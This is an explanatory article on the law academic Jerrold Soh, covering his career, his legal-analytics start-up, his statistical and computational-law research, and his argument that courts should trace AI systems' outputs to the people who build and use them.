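# Jerrold Soh: career and work on law and artificial intelligence

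## Education, legal technology company and posts at Singapore Management University

Jerrold Soh Tsin Howe is an Assistant Professor of Law at Singapore Management University (SMU). He studies how lawyers and courts can use artificial intelligence, and who should be held responsible when an AI system causes harm. Unusually for a law teacher, he has degrees in both law and economics, wrote software before he studied law, and co-founded a company that built prediction tools for lawyers. According to his CV, published by SMU (2026), he trains judges in statistics and AI and does research for Singapore's Ministry of Law. In 2026 he also joined an official working group on legal responsibility for AI agents, which are AI systems that plan steps and use software tools to reach a goal with little human input.

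Soh describes his role as that of a "translator". In an interview for Future Lawyers' *Law & Tech* (2023), he said that his research almost always starts from the technology. He reads the scientific papers on a system, works out which of its features really poses a problem for existing law, and explains that in terms lawyers can use. He also suggested counting a lawyer's or regulator's references to science fiction and Hollywood as a rough test of whether they understand AI.

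### Terms from computing and tort law

Computational law is the use of computing and statistics to analyse, express or apply law. Soh has worked on mapping which precedents judges cite (analysing law), rewriting statutes as code (expressing it), and software that estimates how a court would split a couple's property (close to applying it).

Machine learning means programming a computer by fitting numerical weights to data instead of writing every rule by hand. To predict prison sentences, for example, a programmer would supply past cases, and the computer would adjust its weights until its estimates came close to the sentences that judges had passed. Soh told Future Lawyers that such systems are mostly complicated statistics, good at averages and therefore at finding outliers. His example was a judge who gives much harsher sentences than other judges. A program can flag that judge and allow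 for recorded mitigating factors, but somebody still has to find out the cause, which may be that the judge is reckless or simply drew all the serious cases.

The remaining terms belong to private law. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can claim compensation. Negligence is the tort of causing harm by failing to take the reasonable care one owed the victim. A pedestrian who sues a driver in negligence has to prove that the driver was careless, for instance by looking at a phone. Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm without proof of fault, so the same pedestrian could win without proving carelessness. The choice between the two matters most when someone is harmed and nobody was obviously careless, as can happen when software drives the car.

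### From web development to a law degree

Soh took up web development in 2010, during his compulsory military service, according to Stanford Law School's speaker biography, *Jerrold Soh*. In 2012 he created his first website, a portal for sharing study notes, which he still ran when he taught the data and AI module of SMU's *Graduate Certificate in Law and Technology*. He studied law and economics at the National University of Singapore (NUS) from 2013 to 2018, earning first-class honours in both.

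At first, Soh's programming had little to do with the law. That changed when he began interning at law firms and saw lawyers struggling with problems that programmers had already dealt with, such as tracking document versions, building templates and naming files consistently. Around 2016, a run of news articles appeared about AI lawyers and judges that would take over the profession's work. Soh told Future Lawyers that with his background he had no excuse for not finding out what these systems were. He concluded that the press coverage was badly wrong and that he could build legal AI himself.

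A student group at NUS called alt+Law was already writing software for lawyers, and in September 2016 it showed its projects to Indranee Rajah, then Senior Minister of State for Law and Finance. NUS Law's *Students Lead Innovative Technology for Lawyers* (2016) lists a version control system for legal documents, programs that download legal information automatically, a statistical study of sentencing precedents, and an exploratory report on legal data analysis by Soh and a fellow student, Bu Fan. The group later presented to a government working group on the future of the legal and accounting sectors.

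### Lex Quanta

Lex Quanta, a legal analytics company with four founders, grew out of these circles. Each founder took one area (data, coding, business or law), and Soh took data. Singapore Academy of Law's *A Coffee with... Lex Quanta!* (2018) introduces three of the four, Soh, Bu Fan and Norvin. A Norvin Chan had been among the alt+Law presenters.

Accounts differ on when the company started. Kelvin Tan dates it to September 2016 in *The Legal Magic 8-Ball*, a 2018 interview with Soh. Soh dates it to 2017 in his SMU CV, but an older profile on the course directory Coursalytics, *Jerrold Soh*, lists him as the company's Chief Data Scientist from June 2016. The friends may have worked together for some months before they registered a company, but that is a guess.

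Lex Quanta advised legal organisations on how to structure and use their data, much of which was in unscanned documents. It also wrote its own software. Its best-known product was a simulator that estimated how a Singapore court would divide matrimonial assets after a divorce. A lawyer entered the facts of a case and received an estimate within five to ten minutes.

Divorce suited this treatment because the Court of Appeal had given judges something close to a formula in *ANJ v ANK* (2015). Judges express the spouses' direct financial contributions as one ratio and their indirect contributions, such as caring for the family, as another, and then combine the two. If the first ratio is 70:30 and the second 40:60, equal weighting gives 55:45, which the judge may still adjust. The hard part for a program is estimating the ratios from the facts, which it can do using patterns in past cases. Soh,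 who had volunteered at the family courts as a student, agreed with the Court of Appeal that no equation could settle everything, but he thought software could take over some of the arithmetic in a stressful process.

There is good evidence that the company built a working tool and tested it with practitioners, but very little on which an outsider could judge its accuracy. NUS Law's alumni magazine, *LawLink* (2018), reported tests on over 100 cases and with more than 10 family law firms, but gave no error rate. Soh's claim was modest. He told Tan that the result was like an hour's brief reading of the case law, a first cut to save research time, and he would not disclose much about the model.

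The company planned further simulators for personal injury and commercial disputes. By 2019 it was also designing an ontology, a tree of legal concepts that places each narrow topic under a broader one. Negligence, for example, sits under tort, and particular kinds of negligence sit below that. Soh told Rajoo and Wong (2019), who interviewed him for the online review LawTech.Asia, that such a tree improves case search, and that whoever designs it has to know both the law and how the software will use the tree.

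According to Stanford Law School, Lex Quanta later worked on machine learning projects with the Singapore State Courts, which sit below the Supreme Court. The school does not name the projects. It is unclear whether they included the motor accident simulator that Soh praised in 2023 as perhaps the first court-built outcome simulator open to the public outside China, as he did not mention Lex Quanta when he praised it.

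The company's end date is also uncertain. In his May 2026 CV, Soh lists his time as co-founder as 2017–2021, but in an earlier version posted by SMU (2023), he lists it as 2017 to the present. He does not explain in either version why the role ended, so 2021 could be the year the company closed or only the year he left.

### Lecturer at SMU and the year at Harvard

Soh joined SMU as a lecturer in July 2018, straight after completing his degrees. That October he spoke on "Predicting the Future of Law" to the annual Council of Judges at the Supreme Court. He spent 2019–2020 at Harvard Law School, studying for a Master of Laws (LL.M.) on a scholarship, and wrote his thesis, *Causal Inference with Legal Texts*, under D. James Greiner. Causal inference is the branch of statistics that tries to distinguish causes from mere correlations. He returned to SMU in July 2020 as a tenure-track Assistant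 Professor.

In the same period he was chief editor of *The State of Legal Innovation in Asia-Pacific*, a collection of reports on legal technology across the region. The first edition came out at a Stanford conference in April 2019 and the next at Singapore's TechLaw.Fest in October 2020. His SMU CV lists small grants for both, S$9,680 from the Singapore Judicial College for the first and S$2,000 from a regional industry association for the second.

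Soh was struck in the first edition by how alike the projects were across such a varied region. Nearly everybody was working on document automation, online marketplaces for legal services, or analytics. People applied the tools according to local priorities. In Hong Kong they discussed online dispute resolution for China's Belt and Road trade and infrastructure programme, while in Singapore they discussed it for small claims and personal injury. He told Rajoo and Wong that most of what people called a new wave of legal AI still belonged to a longer first wave, the slow conversion of paper law into electronic law. He pointed out that quantitative funds had appeared in finance only after that stage was over. He thought opening and sharing legal data was the most concrete thing countries could do together, and he has since taken up that cause as leader of the Singapore Open Legal Informatics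 Database.

### The Centre for Computational Law

SMU's largest commitment to the field came in March 2020, when the National Research Foundation, a state funder of science, granted it S$15 million (S$15.2 million according to Soh's CV) for a five-year Research Programme in Computational Law. The grant funded the flagship project of a new Centre for Computational Law, which opened that April under Lim How Khang, who holds degrees in computer science and law. Wong Meng Weng, co-founder of the start-up Legalese, led the research. SMU (2020) named Soh, still a lecturer, a co-investigator, and he became the centre's deputy director in January 2021.

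The programme's main aim was to develop L4, a programming language in which people could write laws and contracts directly. For example, a drafter could write in code that a lease requires rent by the fifth of the month and adds a charge for late payment, and a computer could run that code to work out what each party must do on a given date.

Ordinary programming languages handle this poorly, partly because legal rules have exceptions. A rule may hold only until another rule overrides it, which logicians call defeasibility. Time is another difficulty, since many formal models of contracts had treated it only loosely. The papers listed by the SMU Centre for Computational Law address both problems, and one translates traffic rules into a logic of duties and exceptions for autonomous vehicles. As part of this work, Soh co-authored a 2022 paper on turning legal text into logical formulas.

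SMU had hoped that industry would adopt the language. The centre brought it closer to users through an insurance project with CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics. Soh marks the grant as "delivered" for 2020–2025, but that does not mean law firms or insurers write contracts in the language, and evidence of wide use is lacking.

The Centre for Computational Law appears to have been absorbed into SMU's Centre for Digital Law, though SMU's descriptions of the new centre do not mention a formal merger. The Law Schools Global League's *Singapore Management University* profile lists three research centres at the law school, including the Centre for Digital Law but no longer the Centre for Computational Law. The SMU Centre for Digital Law's *Core Team* list includes both Soh and Lim, and its *Research Clusters* include a Computational Law & LegalTech Lab. The older centre announced the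 third workshop in a series on computational legal studies in 2024, and the Centre for Digital Law reported the fifth in 2026. Soh's CV of May 2026 is inconsistent about when his deputy directorship ended, giving 2025 in the opening paragraph and 2026 in the list of posts.

### Teaching, judicial training and committees

At SMU, Soh has taught Tort Law, Business Law, and an elective called Law and Technology, described in his TechLaw.Fest biography as an "omnibus course". LawTech.Asia published a selection of student essays from SMU's Law and Technology class on legal personhood for advanced AI, liability for cryptocurrency, social media posts as evidence, deepfake pornography, and the legal standard for anonymous data. It does not name the teacher, so the essays show how SMU has taught the subject but may not reflect Soh's own syllabus.

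His course for practising lawyers is better documented. SMU Law Academy's *The Lawyer's Guide to Getting AI Right* (2025) describes a four-hour class in October 2025. The first half covered the technology behind generative AI and how the law might characterise such systems and their "actions". The class then turned to regulation, including the European Union's AI Act, and to lawsuits then under way. This order follows his view that lawyers should understand the technology before arguing about it. The programme's questions included who is liable for an automated vehicle accident and what happens if ChatGPT defames somebody.

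Soh has left open how much technical knowledge a lawyer needs. He told Rajoo and Wong that a weekend of programming may equip a lawyer to build a hackathon prototype, but that real projects also involve security, quality assurance and code review, and that success on a small scale does not guarantee success on a large one.

Since November 2020, Soh has taught a yearly workshop for judges on AI, robotics and law. In 2025 he also taught a two-part workshop on interpreting statistical arguments and a session on writing prompts for AI models, both for the Singapore Judicial College. Since 2023 he has been Principal Examiner for Law and Technology in Part B of Singapore's bar course, which law graduates take before they can practise. The post gives him a say in what new lawyers from any university must know about the subject.

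Soh won the Dean's Teaching Excellence Award from SMU's law school in 2021 and 2024, and the university's Most Promising Teacher Award in 2023 and 2024. Outside the university, his committee work has mostly been for the Singapore Academy of Law, which promotes and develops the legal profession. He advised on the content of LawNet, the academy's legal research database, from 2022 to 2025. He also sat on the academy's law reform subcommittee on robotics and AI in 2024–2025 and joined its committee for promoting legal technology in 2026.

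## Research that uses data and machine learning to study law

Soh's research starts from an unglamorous view of AI. The entire abstract of *The executive's guide to getting AI wrong* (Soh, 2022) is "It's all math. Really." On this view, software can usefully find patterns and anomalies across thousands of cases, but that is far from the AI judges and lawyers that news articles were predicting around 2016.

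Some research supported those predictions. Şulea, Zampieri and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Use of Text Classification in the Legal Domain*, reported an average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalises both false alarms and misses, of 98% for predicting rulings of the French Supreme Court. But their program used the text of the rulings, with parts that revealed the outcome masked. Judges write that text after they have decided, so somebody forecasting a case before the hearing has no comparable text to use. Soh (2024), in *Discovering Significant Topics from Legal Decisions with Selective Inference*, warned that masking may not be enough, because even a section headed "Case Facts" can be slanted towards the result the judge is justifying.

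Soh told Future Lawyers that the goal is more justice, not more technology, and that the tools needed differ from place to place. Indonesia and the Philippines, with huge populations spread over thousands of islands, need different tools from Singapore. He thought Singapore's courts and government had been very forward-looking about legal technology, but that its law firms were a bit behind British and American ones.

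Soh thinks the most promising use of AI against unfairness in the courts is to detect it, for example by flagging a judge whose sentences are unusually heavy. People would then look for the cause, and the remedy would depend on what they found. A reckless judge might have to be removed, while one who was assigned the serious cases may need no correction. If judges have been misapplying a sentencing guideline, somebody should clarify it.

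Soh compares machine learning to iodine paper, which turns blue in starch. By this analogy, a racist model shows that the data behind it were racist too. The analogy is inexact because the builders' choices can also skew a model, for example if they use arrests as a stand-in for crimes.

### Sorting judgments by subject

In *Legal Area Classification* (2019), Soh, Lim How Khang and Ian Ernst Chai asked whether the newest language-processing methods of the time worked well on legal texts. They trained programs to sort 6,227 Singapore Supreme Court judgments into areas of law such as contract and tort. Some programs used older methods based on word statistics. Others used neural networks, which pass data through layers of adjustable weights. Some of these networks were language models already trained on large amounts of general text. All the approaches performed well, even when trained on only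 a few hundred judgments.

Soh told Rajoo and Wong that he found it most interesting that methods without neural networks "already work pretty well". He was sure that neural networks would bring some benefit, but said it could be too small to justify the effort. In his 2024 paper, he gave the length of judgments as one possible reason an older method can outperform newer ones on legal texts. Judgments can run to tens of thousands of words, and the language models of the time could process only a short passage at once. Sorting judgments by subject is also easy compared with other legal tasks, because a judgment about a contract uses many contract terms. Good results on that task do not mean that a method can weigh an argument.

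The finding dates from 2019, and later language models can read long documents and write about them. GPT-4 passed a simulated American bar exam in 2023. In *The Cambridge Law Corpus*, Östling, Sargeant and colleagues (2023) tested it on extracting the outcomes of UK cases, using 638 cases that legal experts had labelled. By November 2026, both SMU and NUS had joined a scheme that offers law schools a commercial AI tool for research, document review and drafting (Laguilles, 2026, *NUS Law joins Legora's legal AI scholars programme*).

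Soh's point is out of date as a guide to what the technology can do, but it still holds as advice about cost, because a simple classifier may be good enough for a narrow sorting job. His interests have also shifted. In *Computational Law in the Digital Age*, Soh (2025) argued for neurosymbolic methods, which combine neural networks with explicit logical rules.

### Ranking precedents by their citations

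In *A Network Analysis of the Singapore Court of Appeal's Citations to Precedent*, published in the 2019 volume of the Singapore Academy of Law Journal, Soh examined which judgments are most central to the work of Singapore's highest court. He downloaded all 987 reported Court of Appeal judgments from 2000 to 2017 and wrote scripts to extract every citation from one to another, checking a random 50 by hand. This gave him a network in which each judgment is a point and each citation is an arrow.

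The simplest ranking counts the arrows pointing at each judgment, but then a citation from an obscure case counts as much as one from a leading case. Soh therefore used two algorithms from web search. PageRank, which powered Google's early search engine, estimates how often a reader would land on a judgment by following citations at random, with occasional jumps to a new case. The other algorithm gives every judgment two scores:

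- authority score = the sum of the hub scores of the judgments that cite it
- hub score = the sum of the authority scores of the judgments it cites

Each score depends on the other, so the computer starts with equal values, then repeatedly recalculates and rescales them until they stabilize. A judgment has high authority if it is cited by judgments that cite many strong authorities.

*Zurich Insurance v B-Gold* (2008), the leading case on interpreting contracts in their context, ranked first by both authority and citations, of which it had 31. The next nine judgments by authority also concerned contracts. The frequency of contract disputes does not fully explain this, because civil procedure came up in 264 judgments and contract in only 146.

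The scores also showed precedents gaining and losing authority. *Sandar Aung v Parkway Hospitals* (2007) had laid the foundations for the contextual approach, but its authority shrank as *Zurich*'s grew. Soh compared the two to substitutes in a market, since a lawyer could cite either for the same proposition. *Zurich* and a later case, *Sembcorp Marine v PPL Holdings* (2013), were more like complements. Their scores rose together because lawyers cite *Zurich* on interpretation and *Sembcorp* on which evidence of context a court may admit. Raw citation counts would not have shown *Sandar*'s decline, because they can never go down.

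Soh concluded that law schools could pay more attention to interpretation as a skill. The suggestion is sensible, but the ranking behind it depends on the algorithm. PageRank ranks *Zurich* eighth and *Sembcorp* 69th. Authority scores tend to favour tight clusters of cases that cite one another, and contract law may be one.

Soh's data left out foreign cases, lower courts and everything before 2000, and he counted critical citations the same as approving ones. He justified counting them equally by arguing that he was measuring influence, and that judges seldom criticise a case that has none. He presented the method as a way to find cases worth reading closely, not as a substitute for reading them.

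His SMU CV lists later work in this area, including a 2021 paper on simulating citation networks and a 2022 study, with Goh Yihan, of how and why High Court judges cite academics.

### Testing topics on the cases that suggested them

For the 2024 paper, Soh wanted a program that could identify which features of a case are associated with winning or losing in an unfamiliar area of law, without a lawyer naming them first. His main data were 22,653 disputes over internet domain names, decided between 1999 and 2016 through the World Intellectual Property Organization. In these disputes, a trademark owner tries to take a domain from whoever registered it and must prove, among other things, that the registrant acted in bad faith. The trademark owners won 89% of the time.

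Soh first deleted the panel's reasoning and decision from each text, along with giveaway words such as "transfer" and "deny". He then compressed what was left into 250 topics, a topic being a group of words and phrases that tend to occur together. To relate the topics to the outcomes he used a LASSO regression, which chooses a weight β for each topic so as to minimise

prediction error + λ × (|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |β₂₅₀|)

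The number λ sets a price on large weights. At a high enough price, most weights fall to exactly zero, and the topics that keep a weight are the selected ones. (Soh's full model also included details of the case and the identity of each panellist, as the adjudicators are called.)

The next step, which is easy to get wrong, is to test whether the selected topics' correlations reflect more than chance. An ordinary significance test gives a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 5%. Among 250 topics with no real correlation, about a dozen would pass by chance. If a researcher picks the topics with the strongest correlations and then tests them on the same cases, the topics will tend to pass because they were picked for those correlations.

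Selective inference corrects for this by calculating how often chance would produce so strong a correlation among only the datasets that would have led to the same selection. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a program keeps only topics that score beyond 2 standard errors in either direction, which a meaningless topic does about 4.6% of the time. One topic scores 2.1. Its ordinary p-value is 3.6%, which looks significant. But every topic the program kept scores beyond 2, so the fair p-value is 3.6 divided by 4.6, or about 78%, which is not significant. To be significant at the 5% level, a topic would need a score slightly above 3.

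The LASSO's selection rule is more complicated, but statisticians have worked out the matching calculation, and Soh used their software. Another solution is to select topics using half the cases and test them on the other half. That wastes data, which is a serious drawback in law, where datasets are often small.

Before Soh added any topics, 49 of the 510 panellists had a significant association with the outcome. With topics from latent semantic analysis, an older method based on word counts, only 8 did, and 32 topics were significant. Given a won case and a lost case, the model ranked the won case higher 91% of the time, up from 82% without topics. As a check, Soh replaced the topics with random noise, and only one noise variable was significant.

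Many of the topics made legal sense. For example, owners of famous marks such as Lego tended to win, though Hugo Boss lost to a respondent who had sold watches under the "BOSS" mark in Hong Kong since the 1970s. Other topics were puzzling, such as one that linked references to Middle Eastern countries with losing. The five complaints Soh read under that topic had failed for different reasons, and he could not say whether the region mattered. He also ran the method on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The topics it found there included complaints by relatives of people abducted in Chechnya, in which the court usually found a violation.

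Critics have long said that the system for resolving domain name disputes favours trademark owners, while defenders say that most complaints are simply strong. Soh found his results consistent with the defenders' view, though he noted that correlations cannot rule out bias. This caveat deserves more weight than he gave it. The panellists wrote the texts that the topics come from, including the accounts of the facts. If some panellists slant those accounts, the topics could reflect the slant, and those panellists would no longer be statistically significant even though they were biased. The result also depends on how the topics are built, since 47 panellists stayed significant when the topics came from a general-purpose language model.

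Soh judged the topics himself from the top five cases for each, and warned of both false positives and false negatives. The older word-count method fitted the outcomes better than both language-model methods he tried. However, he had not tuned the language-model methods, and he expected models that could process longer passages to do better.

### Lawful datasets

All of these studies depended on data that Soh had to collect and clean. He told Chong, in *Embracing data-driven law*, that access to data had been "a recurrent bottleneck" in both his start-up and his academic work. The law can add to the difficulty. In *Building Legal Datasets*, where "legal" means lawful, Soh (2021) examined when researchers may collect, keep, use and share data for machine learning, and compared the data laws of the European Union, China and California.

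These laws cover more than many programmers expect. Under EU law, data are personal even if they identify somebody only indirectly, as a postcode, gender and race might do together. The EU and Chinese laws can also apply to researchers abroad. People may withdraw consent they have already given. Researchers generally cannot publish a dataset that contains personal details unless they anonymise it, which can destroy much of the information in it. Some laws make exceptions for research, but China's law had none.

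Soh expressed the builder's problem as an optimisation:

maximise g(H, y), using only data D ⊆ D_legal and features X ⊆ X_legal

Here H is the trained model, y the true answers and g a measure of performance. Soh pointed out that restricting the data need not make the model worse. A program that detects cats may need no personal data, or the best dataset may already be lawful. The law might even improve a model by keeping out noisy data, though he offered no experiment to show how often this happens. His practical advice to ask the legal questions before collecting any data has firmer support, because obtaining consent afterwards is expensive.

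The paper covers personal data in general, but court records raise the same problem because judgments name people and describe their disputes. Östling and colleagues released their corpus of over 250,000 UK cases only for research and under restrictions, because its content is potentially sensitive. Soh is now a co-investigator on a project to test how well the latest language models can anonymise Singapore court decisions and case files. According to his SMU CV, the Singapore Judicial College awarded the project S$8,450 for 2025–2028.

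### The Singapore Open Legal Informatics Database

Soh's largest attempt to ease the bottleneck is the Singapore Open Legal Informatics Database (SOLID), which he leads with Dirk Hartung, also an assistant professor at SMU. The Ministry of Law is funding it from 2025 to 2028 but has not disclosed the amount. According to Singapore Management University (2025), SOLID will hold machine-readable data on court decisions, statutes, legal scholarship and the structure of the courts. The team wants the statistics to go back to Singapore's independence in 1965.

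SOLID is for questions about the whole legal system, such as how many negligence cases the courts decided in a given year, or whether judgments are getting longer. Existing databases already let lawyers look up individual cases. In 2019, Soh had to write his own scripts to study the length of judgments in a single court, the Court of Appeal. He found that its average judgment had roughly doubled in length between the 2000–2006 and 2006–2012 benches.

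Researchers anywhere will be able to use the data for free, through a website or an interface that lets their programs request it directly. SMU also expects law firms and technology companies to build and test AI tools with SOLID, policymakers to look for trends, and law schools to teach with it. Publishing structured facts about cases, instead of more full texts, may reduce the privacy risk, but some risk remains if a combination of facts still identifies one person.

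Singapore Management University launched the Singapore Open Legal Informatics Database (SOLID) on 18 November 2025 with a consultation on what data people wanted. It planned an early version for the last quarter of 2026 and the full release for the first quarter of 2028. In mid-November 2026, the university's SOLID page described the launch but listed no data release. The team is using language models, among other methods, to extract facts from documents, so the database's value will depend on how carefully people check the results.

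Soh also hopes that SOLID will draw more attention to Singapore law abroad. He told Chong that he and his co-authors had counted close to 800 citations of Singapore cases by courts around the world in 2024, up from 80 in 2019. He would like that number to grow after the database opens, though he admitted it would be hard to isolate the cause of any increase.

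## Why he says lawyers misdescribe AI systems

Soh's view that AI is "all math" also shapes his work on legal responsibility. In his guide for executives, he wrote that most decision-makers probably picture AI through science fiction, and he thinks lawyers, judges and legislators often do too. In *Legal dispositionism and artificially-intelligent attributions* (2023), he argued that AI causes the law less trouble than many lawyers believe, and that much of the apparent trouble comes from describing AI systems as if they acted by their own will.

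### The case for a gap in the law

Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. The passenger was not steering. The programmers did not instruct the car to hit anyone, and they may have been unable to predict what it would do on that street because it learned to drive from data. If nobody was careless, a negligence claim fails, and the pedestrian cannot sue the car because the law treats it as property.

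The NUS law professor Simon Chesterman has called this the "problem of autonomy". Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, listed where the fault might lie: the programmer's code, the operator's oversight, the manufacturer's design, or the algorithm's own learning. Negligence presumes a chain of human causes, which he thinks is weakening. Mejia (2025), in *Persona Ex Machina*, argued more generally that the more independent machines are, the less the law can attribute their actions to owners and users. The argument requires only a harmful act that no human chose, foresaw or could have prevented with reasonable care, so the machine need not be conscious.

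In 2017 the European Parliament suggested making the most sophisticated autonomous robots themselves responsible for making good any damage they cause, by giving them legal status as "electronic persons". Companies already have legal personality, which lets them own property, sign contracts and owe compensation. But legal and technical experts replied in an open letter that the Parliament had overestimated what even the most advanced robots can do, partly because of science fiction. In 2020 the Parliament decided that electronic personality was unnecessary, since what AI systems do is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

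The main change between 2017 and 2020 was in how the Parliament described AI. Soh pointed out that AI had not become less sophisticated in that time.

### Disposition and situation

To explain why the description matters, Soh used attribution theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people assign causes and responsibility for events. Dispositionism explains behaviour mainly by the actor's inner character, preferences or will, and situationism explains it mainly by the actor's circumstances. In *Attributing Legal Consequences to and from AI Systems*, a 2023 blog summary of the article, Soh gave the example of a failed test. A dispositionist would blame the student's laziness or lack of ability, while a situationist would look at how hard the test was and where the student had to study.

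Lawyers tend to explain behaviour by disposition, or character. They ask what a defendant intended and use words such as "dishonest" and "reckless". This makes blame simple, because on this view someone who keeps a lost wallet has shown dishonesty. Situationists reply that people habitually overrate character and overlook circumstances, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. Their best-known evidence is Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment, in which 65% of volunteers followed instructions to give a protesting stranger what they believed were electric shocks of up to 450 volts.

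Soh acknowledged that critics have accused others of misrepresenting and misinterpreting Milgram's experiments. He relied on the more moderate claim that behaviour comes from both disposition and situation, and that the law gives situation too little weight. This concession does little to weaken his argument about AI, which depends on how lawyers describe machines. Those descriptions could be mistaken even if Milgram's volunteers had all refused to obey.

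Soh illustrates this with *Miller v Jackson* (1977), in which a couple, the Millers, sued a cricket club because balls kept landing on their property. Lord Denning, who would have rejected the claim, described the Millers as newcomers who were no lovers of cricket, and the club as having done its best to be polite. The other two judges, who found for the Millers, described a family that could not pick raspberries in its own garden because balls were "falling like thunderbolts from the heavens". Denningَ presented the Millers as people making choices, whereas the majority presented them as people to whom things happened. Soh noticed that the majority even described the balls as if they acted on their own, when players had hit them.

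The case is weaker evidence than it looks. Lord Justice Cumming-Bruce, who wrote of thunderbolts, still joined Denning in refusing to order the club to stop playing. Because judges write their reasons after deciding, Soh's comparison also cannot show whether the description influenced them or only helped them justify the result.

Soh argued that AI systems are "situational characters", a term he took from the legal scholars Jon Hanson and David Yosifon for entities driven more by external forces than by internal ones. On this view, an AI system is like a cricket ball, and its developers, operators and users are like the batters who hit it.

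### Where the weights come from

Soh supported this with a simple program that scores how likely an offender is to commit another crime. A programmer could write the rule by hand:

score = 2 × prior convictions + 3 × violent prior convictions + 1 × age at first conviction

Alternatively, a machine learning program could compute the weights from the records of past offenders:

score = 1.0 × prior convictions + 1.5 × violent prior convictions − 0.1 × age at first conviction

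A person with three prior convictions, one of them violent, who was first convicted at 20 would score 6 + 3 + 20 = 29 under the hand-written rule and 3 + 1.5 − 2 = 2.5 under the learned formula. The scores are on different scales, so the lower one does not mean a lower risk. The important difference is that a person chose the rule's weights, while the formula's weights were learned from data.

The programmer chose the weights in the hand-written rule, while an algorithm computed those in the learned formula. Such algorithms typically start with every weight at zero, which amounts to predicting that nobody will reoffend. Learning the weights can change how a rule treats age. The programmer added points for a late first conviction, but the learned formula subtracts them, as one would expect if the people in the records who were first convicted young reoffended more often.

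Although nobody chose the figure of −0.1, people chose the records, the factors, the learning algorithm and the task, and they decide where to use the score. Soh argued that these choices and the inputs determine what the system does. He applied the same reasoning to neural networks. He wrote that terms like "neuron", "attention" and "memory" are metaphors for arithmetic and mislead even computer scientists.

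He also objected to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for any system that can make decisions independently, which could include a thermostat, while lawyers use it to mean self-government. The Society of Automotive Engineers defines the six levels of driving automation that most legal writers use. Since 2016 it has avoided calling even the most advanced vehicles autonomous, because they still follow algorithms and obey their users' commands.

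A large neural network may have billions of weights, and often nobody can say why it gave a particular answer. Soh accepted that this opacity makes it harder for victims to prove what went wrong, but he denied that it makes a system autonomous. Most people find the legal system opaque, and even the best lawyers often cannot predict it, yet nobody says that it is therefore autonomous and deserves rights. The distinction is useful because the two problems need different remedies. A victim who cannot find a defect needs access to the developer's records or an easier burden of proof, which making the machine a legal person would not provide.

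Soh also asked what changes when somebody links a hundred thousand regressions (formulas fitted to data) together, if a single regression is not autonomous. This argument is less convincing, because large systems can have abilities that their parts lack. A brain can think, for example, although no single nerve cell does. The fact that a system consists of mathematics therefore does not settle what it can do.

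### Search results and inventions in court

Soh found the same split between disposition and situation in lawsuits about Google's search engine. To be liable for defamation, a defendant must have "published" the damaging statement, which roughly means taking part in communicating it to others. In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), an English judge held that Google had not published its search results, because "web-crawling 'robots'" had done all the work without human input. In *Trkulja v Google (No 5)* (2012), an Australian judge held that Google did intend to publish what its automated systems produced, because it had designed them to produce it.

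Australian judges disagreed again in *Defteros v Google*. Victoria's Court of Appeal called the search engine "not a passive tool" and held Google liable, but in 2022 a majority of the High Court of Australia reversed the decision because they thought Google's role was not active enough.

Soh cautioned that the facts also differed. Google had notice of the defamatory material in the *Trkulja* cases but not in *Metropolitan*, and a company that leaves a result up after a complaint looks more like a publisher, however a judge describes its software. *Defteros* fits his pattern least well because it was about a link to a newspaper article. A judge could hold Google fully responsible for its search engine and still think that linking to an article is not publishing it.

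The patent cases began when Stephen Thaler applied for patents around the world that named an AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor. Thaler has written that DABUS "thinks like a person". In 2021 a judge of the Federal Court of Australia accepted that an AI system could be an inventor. He called DABUS semi-autonomous and assumed that it set its own goals and selected its own data. The following year the court's appeal bench found that the evidence did not support those assumptions. It ruled against Thaler, treating the case as an ordinary question about the wording of the Patents Act.

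The English Court of Appeal had already ruled against Thaler in 2021, by two judges to one. Lord Justice Birss, dissenting, thought it was enough that Thaler honestly believed the invention had no human inventor. Soh asked whether anyone would accept such a belief about a fax machine that printed out an invention. If not, Birss must have seen DABUS as more than a machine. However, the majority also accepted that DABUS had made the inventions. Thaler still lost because the statute required an inventor to be a person and gave him no right to inventions made by his machine. Soh agreed that differences between the British and Australian statutes helped explain why the courts had at first disagreed.

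Later rulings also went against DABUS. The High Court of Australia refused to hear an appeal in November 2022, and the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected Thaler's case in December 2023. The Supreme Court said the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a sophisticated tool. In June 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed an application that named Thaler as the inventor and stated that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention. The UK and German rulings fit Soh's view that courts can trace a machine's output to a person, though this is easier with patents because people are more willing to take credit for an invention than responsibility for an accident.

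### When a developer says the system acted alone

Companies have an incentive to describe their products as independent when something goes wrong. Air Canada's chatbot gave a traveller, Mr Moffatt, inaccurate information about fares, and he paid more than he needed to. According to Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal understood the airline to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website.

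Soh had proposed a way for courts to deal with such a defence. The court would first establish what the system technically is, regardless of how anyone has described it. Since judges may lack the expertise, whoever claims that a system is autonomous should have to prove it. Whatever it found, the court would then identify everyone who shaped the system's behaviour and weigh their contributions. It could divide compensation accordingly. A contract cannot be divided that way, so it might bind whoever contributed most.

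Suppose a company sells a delivery robot with a warning not to use it on ice. A shop sends it out on ice anyway, and it slides into a pedestrian. The company could not avoid liability just by saying that the robot chose its own route. The court would consider how the company trained and tested the robot, what engineers could have achieved at the time, and the shop's decision to ignore the warning.

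It makes sense to put the burden of proof on the developer, who has the technical records. But Soh gave no way to measure contributions, and a court may struggle to compare a choice of training data with a careless instruction from a user. The test also does not rebut the strongest argument for a gap, which is that people can shape a system's behaviour without being careless. If everyone involved took reasonable care, the victim's negligence claim still fails. Soh noted that his approach might support no-fault compensation but left that for future work.

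### Agents that browse, send email and buy things

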